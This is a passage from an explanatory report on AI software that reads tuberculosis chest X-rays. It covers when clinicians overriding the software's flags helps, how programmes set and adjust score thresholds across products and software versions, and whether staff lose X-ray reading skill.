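The example treats all mistakes as equally bad, so an override helps if it is right more than half the time. In screening, how sure the reader needs to be depends on whether they are dismissing someone the software flagged or adding someone it didn't. If a programme considers one missed patient as bad as 50 unnecessary tests, a dismissal is worthwhile only if the reader is at least 98% sure that the person is healthy, while an addition is worthwhile if the chance of disease is just 2%. In Viet Nam's district facilities, only 1.4% of the people readers added had the disease, which is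 below even that low threshold.

Guo and colleagues tested their theory on 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition models. When errors overlapped less than the theory's threshold, combining the answers raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. Above the threshold, the gain was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The formula for the threshold is exact only for partners of similar skill who do little better than chance, so a tuberculosis clinic can't use it to determine how much overlap is too much. But the records from Yichang resemble the bottom row of the table, since the radiologists there found none of the 44 patients the software had missed.

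Neither condition held in another recent test. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of a small language model and human raters to questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The model answered 68.9% correctly, and the raters' majority answer was correct on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the raters were right on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect choice between them could have added 8.9 points to the model's score. Choosing by confidence added 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

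### Where people and AI together did better

The best-known success is a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives interim results in which AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44.3%.

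But no group in the trial had its mammograms read by AI alone. The AI sorted the mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and it helped the radiologists look for cancers. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists do better with this AI than without it, but it can't show whether radiologists using the AI did better or worse than the AI would have done alone.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of what radiologists may add and remove. The British study, in which Google researchers took part, used past mammograms from about 45,600 women and replaced the second of two human readers with Google's AI. Pairs of human readers settled the cases where the first reader and the AI disagreed about recalling a woman for more tests. At one of the two centres, they also reviewed the cases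 where both recommended recall.

This review raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which spared roughly 3,900 healthy women a recall. It also lowered sensitivity from 65.4% to 49.2%, which meant about 117 fewer cancers were detected. The loss was greatest among cancers otherwise found only at the next screening round, three years later. The first reader and the AI had together detected 34.0% of these before the review, but only 8.1% were still counted as detected after it. Among cancers that appeared between the two rounds, the share fell from 32.4% to 8.8%.

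In 36 of the 84 cancers where human readers overruled the AI and the position was known, the AI had correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong place. Someone who checks the marked area and finds nothing there will reasonably dismiss the warning. The final result was about as accurate as ordinary reading by two people and took less work, but most of the early detection that the AI offered was lost.

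In other experiments, people did better than the AI, though sometimes only slightly. Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers on questions where it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. With only 122 questions, that 0.6-point margin is too small to mean much, and people improved mostly by adopting the model's correct suggestions rather than by catching its errors.

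The clearest gain from combining people with AI comes from a trivia tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams with AI partners. On one type of question, the humans first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems and made the final choice. Teams did better than either the humans or the AI alone. They still made both kinds of error, failing to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of cases and giving up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. In 5.5% of cases they reached a correct answer that neither the humans nor the AI had given at first, a kind of gain that Guo and colleagues' theory leaves out.

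The tournament's conditions were close to ideal for a team of people and AI. Its writers designed the questions so that people and AI would find different parts hard, the players were experts, and they could watch how each AI performed from round to round. A clinician who reads the same X-ray as the software, and never learns what happened to the patients they dismissed, lacks all of these advantages except perhaps expertise.

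## What can a less accurate human reader still add?

A clinician who reads X-rays less accurately than the software can still find patients it would miss, mostly by doing things other than reading X-rays. Staff can ask about symptoms, examine children, retake a bad image, look for other diseases and bring people back for another test. They can do all of this without the power to dismiss the software's flags. The best reasons to dismiss a flag are an obvious artefact, such as a necklace lying over the lungs, and scars from old tuberculosis. But staff can usually deal with an artefact by repeating the X-ray, and even specialist radiologists sometimes mistake active disease for old scars.

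### Information that isn't in the X-ray

The score from most tuberculosis software doesn't reflect whether the patient has coughed for a month or shares a room with someone who has the disease. A programme can use this information by also testing anyone with symptoms, as the Médecins Sans Frontières project in Manila does.

In early 2023, a few months after the software arrived, Phillips, Galvan and colleagues interviewed the project's staff and people it had screened (*Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, 2026). One woman said her X-ray had been negative but her sputum test positive. In Viet Nam's mobile vans, a similar practice found 35 patients whose X-rays a radiologist had read as negative.

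Clinical information matters most when the X-ray is least reliable, as in advanced HIV. Ruano Camps and colleagues report that laboratory tests at the Maputo clinic confirmed tuberculosis in eight of the 143 patients with the lowest scores, too many for a clinic to send everyone with a low score home.

A nurse with a questionnaire can identify people with symptoms without looking at the X-ray. But a clinician who cancelled tests for flagged people because they felt well would miss many tuberculosis cases, since most of the confirmed patients in Manila had no symptoms.

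### Children

WHO recommends the software only for people aged 15 and over, so a person still has to read younger children's X-rays. About 1.18 million children under 15 fell ill with tuberculosis in 2024, 11% of all patients (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Applications and prospects of artificial intelligence in the auxiliary diagnosis*).

Tuberculosis often looks different in children. A typical sign is swollen lymph nodes in the chest, and a staff member in Manila said the software didn't seem to pick these up. An X-ray from the side can help show the nodes, but the products process only frontal images, as Geric, Qin and colleagues (2023) note in *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays*.

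Both the software and expert readers miss many cases of tuberculosis in children. In Brazil, *Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis* tested CAD4TB on 179 children with tuberculosis or other diseases. It flagged about 13 of the 25 with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, and its specificity was 86%. *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* tested four specialists, each with more than 15 years of experience, on children's X-rays. They found 31% of confirmed cases among Mozambican children under three and 46% among children in Spain, with a specificity of about 95% in both. The studies covered different children, and the Mozambican group had only ten confirmed cases, so we can't tell whether the specialists or the software would do better on the same X-rays.

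Laboratory tests also often miss tuberculosis in children. Young children rarely cough up sputum, and Lu and colleagues put the sensitivity of the standard Xpert test for lung tuberculosis in children at only 51–66%. A clinician must therefore often decide on treatment without proof, using the child's symptoms and contact with people who have tuberculosis. WHO publishes step-by-step guides for this decision, and Doctors Without Borders' *WHO algorithms could double number of children treated for TB* reports that using them can nearly double the number of children who start treatment, though some of the extra children may not have the disease. In these cases, the clinician needs the authority to treat a child who has no positive test.

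This gap may shrink. Lu and colleagues describe a study of 620 children in which fine-tuning CAD4TB raised its AUC from 0.58, close to chance, to 0.72. Software trained on adults may already help with children who have been diagnosed. In *Computer-aided detection for radiological disease severity classification on chest radiograph in children*, two products separated severe from milder disease with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.82. Doctors need this distinction to decide which children can receive a shorter, four-month treatment.

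### Bad images and missing results

In the Chinese township study, the software never read 305 of 4,010 X-rays (7.6%) because it failed to import them. If active tuberculosis was as common in these as in the rest, about six of them showed it. The local radiologists, who recognised a third of the X-rays showing active tuberculosis, would have caught about two of the six. They are a useful backup, but a clinic would do better to have someone check for missing results and upload those images again.

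The software misreads some of the images that do reach it. Staff in Manila told Phillips and colleagues that it tended to flag people who hadn't breathed in fully, and that it had trouble telling nipple shadows and the soft tissue of the neck from signs of disease. These are impressions from daily work, and the study didn't measure how often such errors occurred.

A radiographer who notices a shallow breath or a necklace can repeat the X-ray. If the problem is nipple shadows, the radiographer can first stick small markers on the skin. The software then scores the new image, and if the score is below the threshold, the person goes home under the same rule as everyone else. The radiographer judges only whether the image is good enough, which is already part of the job, and not whether the person has tuberculosis.

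Staff also need the power to stop using the software. One person in Manila warned that a threshold chosen for one X-ray machine doesn't carry over to a different model, and Gelaw and colleagues had found three models on which CAD4TB failed. If the software starts flagging twice as many people the week after a new machine arrives, someone should be able to suspend it until a technician has checked the scores. Suspending the software is a bigger step than dismissing one flag, but it takes less skill at reading X-rays because staff can spot the problem from the number of flags alone.

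### Heart disease and other findings

An X-ray taken for tuberculosis also shows the heart, the large blood vessels and the lining of the lungs, where a reader might find other problems. Kenya's 2016 national survey X-rayed 62,484 people aged 15 and over in their communities. Clinical officers with training in X-rays marked 6,425 images as suggesting tuberculosis and another 5,124 as abnormal in some other way.

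In *If not TB, what could it be?* (Mungai, Joekes and colleagues, 2021), specialist radiologists reread 1,123 of the X-rays that the officers had marked. The most common abnormality was an enlarged heart, which can result from high blood pressure or disease of the heart muscle. It appeared on 259 X-rays, or 23%, compared with 40 that looked like active tuberculosis. Another 36 suggested chronic lung disease, and nine showed a mass in the middle of the chest.

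But the radiologists called 522 of the 1,123 X-rays normal. The survey had encouraged its officers to mark anything doubtful, to miss as few tuberculosis patients as possible. A programme that sent everyone the officers marked to a hospital would refer almost as many people with normal X-rays as with abnormal ones. The benefit to patients is also unclear. The survey's rules required staff to link people with other abnormalities to a health facility, but Mungai and colleagues couldn't find out whether this happened or what doctors there diagnosed.

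A high score with a negative sputum test is a good reason to look at the X-ray again. *Assessment of non-tuberculosis abnormalities on digital chest x-rays with high CAD4TB scores* (Ngosa, Moonga and colleagues, 2023) covers 525 people in Zambia and South Africa who scored at least 70 out of 100 but had no confirmed tuberculosis and no history of it. Two radiologists agreed that 245 of them (47%) had some other abnormality. The most common were fluid or thickening around the lungs and an enlarged heart, and 2% had a lump that might be cancer.

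The software can also miss other serious diseases. *Incidental radiological findings during clinical tuberculosis screening in Lesotho and South Africa* describes a patient who scored below the threshold despite having a malformed blood vessel in the lung, which can cause severe complications. A second patient had a collapsed lung and scored above the threshold, but the software's map of suspicious areas didn't mark the collapse.

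Many products now report more than tuberculosis. Geric and colleagues counted nine certified products in 2023, eight of which also reported other findings. Only three of the products had published results checked against CT scans, which show the chest in much more detail. The published studies probably overstate accuracy, because most compared people already known to have a disease with people known not to. WHO approved six products in 2025 as tools for detecting tuberculosis, according to EATG, so a buyer can't assume that their other findings are equally reliable.

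A person who is bad at spotting tuberculosis on X-rays may still be good at spotting other diseases. The township radiologists in Cao and colleagues' study missed most of the X-rays with active tuberculosis, but they recognised 126 of 136 with pneumonia and 18 of 21 with a lump in the lung. They also made 467 false calls of pneumonia. As with tuberculosis, these figures probably overstate the radiologists' accuracy, because the expert panel didn't reread every X-ray. Cao and colleagues' product, JF CXR-1, also gives separate scores for pneumonia and lumps.

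A reader looking for other diseases doesn't need to delay the sputum test. They can read the flagged X-rays afterwards, starting with those of people who tested negative. Checking the unflagged X-rays as well would catch patients like the one with the malformed vessel, but it would use up the reading time the software was meant to save.

### After the flag

People who are screened need someone to explain what their results mean. One man in Manila believed the computer could detect all his diseases, and some people took a score below the threshold as proof that they were healthy. Another man said he would rather see a doctor who could work out what was wrong with him.

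Staff also have to get a usable sample. WHO has suggested testing tongue swabs only when a person can't produce sputum, because swabs miss more cases. A worker who helps someone cough up sputum may therefore prevent a missed diagnosis without looking at the X-ray.

People who test negative may need to come back. In *Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey*, Ruperez, Busang and colleagues (2025) tried to follow up 254 people from four communities in Zambia and South Africa who had scored at least 70 but had no confirmed tuberculosis. Of these, 162 completed the follow-up, a median of nine months after the first X-ray. Many of the others had moved away, or staff couldn't find them at home after several visits.

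Ten of the 162 had developed tuberculosis, a rate of about 7% a year. Five tested positive at follow-up, and the other five had started treatment in the meantime, possibly without laboratory proof. Some of the ten may have caught a new infection since the survey. Another 64 people (40%) had improved, while 70 (43%), including most of the ten, had symptoms or an X-ray that had got worse or stayed very abnormal.

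Staff tested sputum from 92 people at the follow-up and found those five patients, or about 18 tests per patient. The Delhi programme needed about 19 tests per patient among people it had just flagged. Tuberculosis was very common in the communities that Ruperez and colleagues studied, so other programmes might find fewer patients this way. Still, going back to people with high scores and negative tests looks like a much better use of staff time than rereading X-rays to dismiss flags.

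Staff may feel answerable for decisions that the software now makes. In Manila, some wanted the power to overrule it in both directions. One wanted to test people below the threshold, but said this would use up resources. A radiologist described having to write a report on a flagged X-ray that looked normal, and sometimes ticking the software's finding "even though I don't agree". Such a report wrongly suggests that a second reader confirmed the finding.

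The remedy is to let the radiologist record "no abnormality seen" while the sputum test goes ahead anyway. The programme then has a record of the disagreement, and the laboratory result shows whether the radiologist or the software was right. After a few hundred such cases, the programme would know how many tuberculosis patients it would miss if the radiologist could dismiss flags, which can't be learned from the Vietnamese records.

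### When a dismissal might be right

Dismissing a flag because of an artefact makes most sense when nobody can repeat the X-ray, for instance because the van has already left. A clearly visible button is a good explanation for a flag. But none of these studies measured how reliably staff recognise artefacts, and a button doesn't rule out disease elsewhere in the lungs.

A reader who could reliably tell old scars from active disease would spare far more people a test, because the software often flags people who have recovered from tuberculosis. The township radiologists couldn't do this reliably, because they recognised old tuberculosis on 33 of the 77 X-rays that showed it, and the expert panel rejected 65 of their 98 reports of it.

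Specialists also had trouble telling active tuberculosis from old damage. The X-rays reread in Kenya included those of 27 people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. The radiologists, who also knew each person's age, sex, symptoms and reported HIV status, read 11 of the 27 as active tuberculosis and eight as damage from an old infection. (Xpert can detect dead bacteria from a past episode, so a few of the eight may not have been ill.) The radiologists read 101 X-rays as old damage, so at least 8% of those people had confirmed disease. That is higher than the 5.2% among the flagged people tested in Delhi, a rate high enough to justify testing.

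A history of tuberculosis is no reason to think a dismissal is safer. In Ruperez and colleagues' follow-up, eight of the 105 people with past tuberculosis developed it again, compared with two of the 57 others. These numbers are too small to show that the first group was at higher risk.

A programme also cannot count on readers to agree about what else might explain a flag. The two radiologists in Ngosa and colleagues' study each had about 20 years of experience, yet they disagreed on 37% of the X-rays about whether any other abnormality was present. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance.

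A recent negative sputum test is a better reason to skip another one. At the 7% yearly rate in Zambia and South Africa, about one in 170 people would develop tuberculosis within a month of a negative test, so testing them again that soon would find very few patients. Within a year, about one in 14 would develop it, so a new flag would justify another test. Staff can decide from the date of the last laboratory result, without interpreting the X-ray.

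## Who sets the threshold, and how?

The people who run a screening programme usually choose its threshold, though some makers control the setting. The choice affects far more patients than any single X-ray reading, and Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, call a threshold a "clinical resource-allocation policy". Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, analysed a survey of 9,912 people in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Raising the threshold of CAD4TB version 7 from 20 to 40 would have cut the number of people sent for a sputum test from about 3,300 to about 1,000, but raised the number of missed patients from 20 to 33, out of the 99 the survey found.

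### Four ways to choose the number

The simplest method is to keep the maker's preset. For qXR this is 0.50. For version 7 of CAD4TB, Carnimeo and colleagues give the maker's recommendation as 60, while Scott and colleagues give it as 50. Keeping the preset takes no effort and sometimes works well, but the maker doesn't know how common tuberculosis is in a given district or how many tests the laboratory can run.

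*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 52,835 people screened with qXR in Uganda. The team estimates that the preset threshold would have found 79% of tuberculosis patients and that a threshold of 0.1 would have found 90%. The lower threshold raised the share of people flagged from 5.4% to 16.9%. The team could test that many people because it had spare capacity for research.

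A second method is a local study in which everyone gives sputum, whatever their X-ray looks like. WHO's tropical disease research programme offers a toolkit for such studies, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, which it published in 2021. A local study is the most reliable method and the most expensive. If 1% of people have tuberculosis, it takes about 10,000 tests to find 100 patients, and a sensitivity of 80% measured on 100 patients could still be off by about eight percentage points either way. Creswell, Vo and colleagues (2023), in *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software*, call such studies impractical for many programmes, which would also have to repeat them whenever the software or the population changed.

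A programme can also start from a target sensitivity, say finding 90% of patients. It then takes the highest threshold that achieves this and accepts however many tests that requires. This method needs data on patients with low scores as well as high ones, from either a local study or a similar place.

Finally, a programme can set the threshold according to how many tests it can run. If the laboratory can test a third of the people screened, the programme picks the threshold that flags a third of them. This method requires only the scores of a few hundred local X-rays, with no sputum results. But it doesn't show how many people with tuberculosis score below the threshold.

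A programme can use different thresholds for different groups. Sung and colleagues calculated four thresholds by age and sex, so that the lowest-scoring person tested in each group would have about a 2% chance of a positive result. The threshold was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women of 40 and over. With the same number of false alarms, screening with four thresholds found 76.9% of patients, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold. This gain is small, and it requires staff to keep three more thresholds up to date.

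### Three thresholds in Tondo

The most detailed account of how a programme chose its threshold comes from the Médecins Sans Frontières project in Tondo, Manila. Carnimeo and colleagues published it in August 2026.

Before the screening site adopted the software, its radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test because of their X-rays. The team ran the same 641 images through CAD4TB and ranked them by score. The 224th highest score was 27.03, so a threshold of about 27 would have flagged as many people as the radiologists had referred. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer patients, and planned to raise the threshold if necessary.

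The laboratory could handle 30 referrals a day from the software, and the site screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could flag at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks it flagged 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%. A threshold of 28 would have flagged 29 of them, so the team raised the threshold to 28. The evidence was weak, because with only 88 people the true rate at the original threshold could have been between about 28% and 48%. But over the following months the rate stayed between 32% and 34%, which the laboratory could manage.

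After almost eight months, the team looked at test results by score. Seven of the 473 samples (1.5%) from people scoring 28 to 31 had tested positive, compared with 12 of 347 (3.5%) from those scoring 32 to 35. In July 2023 the team raised the threshold to 32. Staff had at first resisted making the screening less sensitive, but these figures helped persuade them.

| Threshold | People screened | Referred by score | Positive on Xpert | Patients found per 100 screened |
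|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 33 (37.5%) | 2 | 2.3 |
| 28 | 7,994 | 2,608 (32.6%) | 392 | 4.9 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 1,396 (24.7%) | 239 | 4.2 |

The three rows include all 633 patients the project found, but the study doesn't explain why they cover about 1,000 fewer people than the 14,739 it reports screening.

Médecins Sans Frontières also increased the supply of tests during the project by buying two more Xpert machines and hiring a technician for each. A programme able to do this can either raise the threshold or pay for more tests.

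### How many referrals saved per missed case?

After the threshold changed from 28 to 32, there were about 79 fewer referrals and seven fewer patients found for every 1,000 people screened. That is about 12 referrals avoided for each case missed.

The test results by score suggest a much better ratio. Carnimeo and colleagues counted how many of the people tested while the threshold was 28 would have been left out at a threshold of 32. The higher threshold would have avoided 402 tests and missed seven of 340 patients, or about 57 tests avoided per missed case.

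The two estimates differ because the first compares different groups of people. Raising the threshold can only cause the software to miss patients who score between the old and new thresholds, and they made up about 2% of those found. On its own, the change should have lowered the yield from 4.9% to about 4.8%, but it fell to 4.2%. The referral rate should have fallen to about 27%, but it fell to 24.7%, so the people who came after July probably had fewer suspicious X-rays. The team may have been visiting different neighbourhoods, or returning to places where it had already found many of the patients. Chance could also explain much of the fall in yield.

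The estimate of 57 is therefore more believable but still uncertain, because it is based on seven patients. Some of them might have been tested anyway because they had symptoms.

The same data show what would have happened at higher thresholds, including the maker's recommended 60.

| Threshold raised | Tests saved | Further patients missed | Tests saved per missed patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 28 to 32 | 402 | 7 | 57 |
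| From 32 to 40 | 561 | 19 | 30 |
| From 40 to 50 | 401 | 23 | 17 |
| From 50 to 60 | 215 | 39 | 6 |

At a threshold of 60, the project would have missed 88 of the 340 patients, or 26%. The last increase in the threshold would have saved few tests per missed patient. Only about one in six of the people the project flagged tested positive, so using the saved tests on others it flagged could hardly have found enough patients to make up for those missed. As in Yichang, a modest rise in the threshold saved many tests per missed case, and further rises saved fewer.

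### Why match radiologists who may be less accurate?

Software set to refer the same share of patients as the radiologists it is meant to replace can still be more or less accurate than they are. With the same number of follow-up tests, it will find more people with tuberculosis if it ranks patients better than the radiologists do, and fewer if it ranks them worse.

Equal referral rates don't ensure similar sensitivity, though Carnimeo and colleagues expected them to, because two readers can each refer 35% of people and pick out different ones. Their study didn't compare the accuracy of the software and the radiologists. The software may well have been better there, but in KwaZulu-Natal a senior radiologist would have sent 20.2% of people for a test, while version 7 of CAD4TB had to send 33.5% to find about as many patients.

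The method kept referrals at about a third of people, which staff were already used to, so the new software didn't disrupt their work. The team hoped this would make staff more willing to accept it. The rate also happened to match what the laboratory could handle. A backlog of samples would have delayed results, and because many people in Tondo move often for work, they would have been harder to find again. The method also let the team choose a starting threshold before it had any sputum results to compare with the scores.

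Matching the software to local readers can reproduce a bad referral rate. The radiologists in Yichang named tuberculosis in fewer than 1% of their reports. A programme that matched the software to them would have set a very high threshold and missed many patients whom the software could have found. The local readers' rate is therefore best treated as a starting point, as it was in Tondo, and revised once test results come in.

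### The same number in different products

A threshold that works for one product can be badly wrong for another. The clearest evidence comes from Dhaka, Bangladesh, where Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis*, tested five products on X-rays from 23,954 people. Almost all had symptoms. Everyone in the analysis had an Xpert result, so the study avoids the problem of people with low scores going untested. All five products were more accurate than the three Bangladeshi radiologists who read the images.

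To find at least 90% of patients, the products needed very different thresholds:

| Product | Threshold needed for 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| InferRead DR | below 0.34 |
| CAD4TB | 0.50 |
| qXR | below 0.60 |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR | below 0.60 |
| JF CXR-1 | below 0.93 |

The products at the two extremes, InferRead DR and JF CXR-1, were equally accurate overall, with an AUC of 0.85 each. But JF CXR-1 gave scores above 0.95 to almost every patient and to many healthy people. At a threshold of 0.8, it found 93.0% of patients and would have saved about half of the Xpert tests. At the same threshold, InferRead DR found only 35.4% of patients but would have saved 90.5% of the tests. A clinic that switched from JF CXR-1 to InferRead DR and kept the threshold at 0.8 would go from missing one patient in 14 to missing almost two in three.

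*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, a later comparison of 12 products in South Africa, found the same problem. At a threshold score of 0.5, the products' sensitivity ranged from under 50% to 89.1%, according to Chen and colleagues' review.

### What happens after an update

Updating a product can have the same effect as replacing it. Fehr and colleagues ran three successive versions of CAD4TB on the KwaZulu-Natal X-rays. Overall accuracy was almost the same, with AUCs between 0.78 and 0.80, but the same score meant different things in different versions.

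| CAD4TB version | Patients missed at threshold 40 (of 99) | People sent for a test at threshold 40 | Threshold that matches the radiologist's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 27.0% | 40 |
| 6 | 11 | 45.9% | 47 |
| 7 | 33 | 10.3% | 20 |

A programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 and left the threshold at 40 would miss three times as many patients. Staff might not see this as a fault, because the laboratory would have less than a quarter as many samples to test and a larger share of them would be positive.

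*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shift in 6,524 people from South Africa and Lesotho. Version 6 needed a threshold of 52 to find 90% of patients, and version 7 needed 21. The version 7 threshold also varied by X-ray machine, from 7 to 39 across five systems, though the 39 came from a group with only 17 patients.

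Updates can also raise scores. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of Lunit versions in which the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold would have cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%, and a clinic would have quickly noticed the many extra referrals.

Makers generally don't disclose what they have changed, and Fehr and colleagues want regulators to make them do so. Chen and colleagues advise programmes to run a new version alongside the old one before switching, and to keep a way of going back. A programme could also use the Tondo team's initial method, running a few hundred stored X-rays through the new version to find the score that flags as many people as before. This would protect the laboratory from a sudden change in workload, but it wouldn't show whether the new version finds the same patients.

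The pilot phase of the KwaZulu-Natal survey showed that a threshold from elsewhere can fail. Staff screened 1,090 people with version 5 at a threshold of 60, which earlier studies of clinic patients had supported. The software flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays that the radiologist later read as abnormal, and staff had to visit people at home to collect the missing sputum samples. The team therefore began the main survey at a threshold of 25.

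That number was low enough to send more than half of the participants for a test and to find patients whom the radiologist would have missed. Of the 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis, 19 had X-rays that the radiologist read as normal, and 15 of those had no symptoms, so they were tested only because of the score. So many tests are easier to justify in a survey meant to measure how much disease there is than in a clinic.

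### Why routine records make the software look too sensitive

Most programmes can't test everyone, so they judge a threshold from records that include test results for only some of the people screened. This partial verification makes the threshold look safer than it is. If a programme tests only people who score at least 28, the sensitivity calculated from its records will be 100% at that threshold, however many people with tuberculosis scored lower and were never tested.

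The Tondo project tested some people below the threshold because they had symptoms or a radiologist was worried, but too few to solve the problem. Carnimeo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. Raising the threshold can't increase sensitivity in the same patients, so these figures must partly reflect who was tested. Among people scoring 24 to 27, just below the old threshold, one of 53 samples was positive. The rate was about the same among people scoring 28 to 31, but one positive result is too few to draw a conclusion from.

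Sung and colleagues' estimate of how many patients the preset found depends heavily on what they assume about people who weren't tested. Their figure of 79% assumes that one in 1,000 people scoring below 0.1 had tuberculosis. If three in 1,000 did, the preset found only 66% of patients. A score below 0.1 did not lead to a sputum test, and 83% of everyone screened scored that low. Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues faced the same problem with a national survey in Lesotho in *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*. Chen and colleagues report that different ways of accounting for the untested people in Lesotho changed the estimated share of the population with tuberculosis from 0.83% to 2.72%.

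The project in Viet Nam's district facilities tried to allow for this. It adapted an iterative method, in which a programme starts with a rough threshold and refines it as results come in. As *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* describes it, the team did the following every quarter:

1. It calculated, for each possible threshold, what share of the confirmed patients scored at or above it.
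2. It kept only the thresholds at which this share was above 95%.
3. Among those, it chose the one whose positive predictive value came closest to a target of 20%.

The team knew that the first figure was too high, so it asked for 95% in the hope that the true sensitivity would be around 90%, the level WHO wants from such a test. But this five-point allowance was a guess, and the Ugandan figures suggest that the real gap can be larger.

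The method gave thresholds of 0.615, 0.677 and 0.654 in the three quarters, slightly above the 0.60 in use. Physicians decided who got a test, so the data behind the calculation changed when they began to accept more of the software's flags. The calculated threshold could therefore have changed even if the software and the patients had not.

Repeating the method could also raise the threshold too far. Suppose a programme tests only people the software flags, and every quarter it raises the threshold to the point that keeps 95% of the patients it has just confirmed. After five rounds it would find only 77% as many patients as it did at the start (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), but it would still record 95% each quarter. To prevent this, the programme has to test some people below the threshold, ideally a random sample.

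Creswell and colleagues describe another check for programmes that have a human reader. For a short period, the reader and the software read the same X-rays, and anyone whom either marks has a sputum test. If none of the people marked only by the reader has tuberculosis, the software's threshold is at least as sensitive as the reader. In Viet Nam, ten of the 720 people whom only the physicians had marked had tuberculosis, so the threshold of 0.60 narrowly failed this check. The check can't find patients whom both the reader and the software missed.

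### Who can change it

According to Creswell and colleagues, some products come with a default threshold that a programme can change only together with the manufacturer, while others leave the choice entirely to the user. Several of the health workers interviewed for *Early user experience and lessons learned using ultra-portable digital X-ray* (2023) found choosing a threshold an obstacle to using the software at all. The study recommends a written procedure for changing the threshold.

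In practice, whoever runs the project often sets the threshold. In Tondo, this was the Médecins Sans Frontières team, which consulted its staff and asked the Manila Health Department how many samples the laboratories could take. In Viet Nam, the project set the threshold above the maker's preset to reduce false alarms, reasoning that physicians were also reading every X-ray. The programme therefore depended on district physicians to notice patients who scored between 0.50 and 0.60, and they found few patients below the threshold.

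Control over the threshold seems to make staff more comfortable with the software. Carnimeo and colleagues found that staff in Tondo grew more confident as they followed the results and saw the threshold adjusted in response. They cite similar findings from *Tweaking algorithms*, David and colleagues' study of the politics of this software in global health. In that study, being able to adjust the threshold eased some users' concerns.

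But adjusting a threshold gives users only limited control. In a review that David also co-wrote, Geric and colleagues point out that makers and regulators leave calibration to users, some of whom lack the data and money to do it properly. The companies are often listed on stock markets in wealthy countries, while most of the patients live in poor ones. Geric and colleagues call for regulation of calibration, acceptable business models, and authority for states and patients over their own data. A clinic that can move its threshold from 28 to 32 still can't decide when the maker replaces the software version that produces the score, or find out what has changed.

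The people being screened have even less influence. Chen and colleagues argue that affected communities should help decide how many missed patients and unnecessary tests are acceptable. The interviews that informed the Tondo threshold were with ten health workers and five people from Médecins Sans Frontières and the national tuberculosis programme.

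## Do staff lose the skill to read X-rays?

No published study seems to have tested how well staff read X-rays for tuberculosis without the software both before it was introduced and after they had used it for some time, so we don't know whether they lose skill. The nearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where one study found that doctors detected fewer growths on their own after AI was introduced, and another found no lasting change.

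Direct evidence of skill loss is scarce across medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, based on searches of four databases in July and August 2026. Its only evidence that doctors lost unaided skill comes from the colonoscopy study. Sánchez selected the studies alone and didn't aim to include every relevant one, so there may be others.

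### Who has a skill to lose?

Deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability through reliance on a machine, can only happen to someone who had the ability. Many of the places that use the software had almost no one who could read X-rays. In 2022 the public health service of Adamawa State in Nigeria had two certified radiologists for about 4.5 million people, according to Creswell and colleagues. In some programmes they describe, lay workers use the software's score to decide who should give sputum. These workers don't lose any reading skill, but they do depend on the software. A software failure can cause major delays in screening, particularly if there is no reader on site.

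A new clinician who joins a clinic that already has the software may never learn to read X-rays well. To detect this, researchers would have to compare such clinicians with ones who trained without the software, because tests before and after a year of work would show little loss in someone who started with little skill.

Experienced readers can lose practice, and how much they lose depends on how the clinic divides the work. In Tondo, radiologists read every X-ray until November 2022, and after that only the roughly one third that scored above the threshold. In the invented screening camp, the 116 flagged X-rays include those from 18 of the 20 tuberculosis patients, so a reader who sees only flagged X-rays keeps most of their practice in recognising tuberculosis but loses most of it in recognising healthy lungs. In parallel reading, the reader keeps all of this practice, provided they look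 at the image before the score.

Taking a good X-ray is a different skill from reading one, and the software doesn't replace it. *Operational feasibility of the ultra-portable digital X-rays with Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* surveyed ten Nigerian radiographers, who all considered themselves proficient at operating their portable machine.

### What staff say

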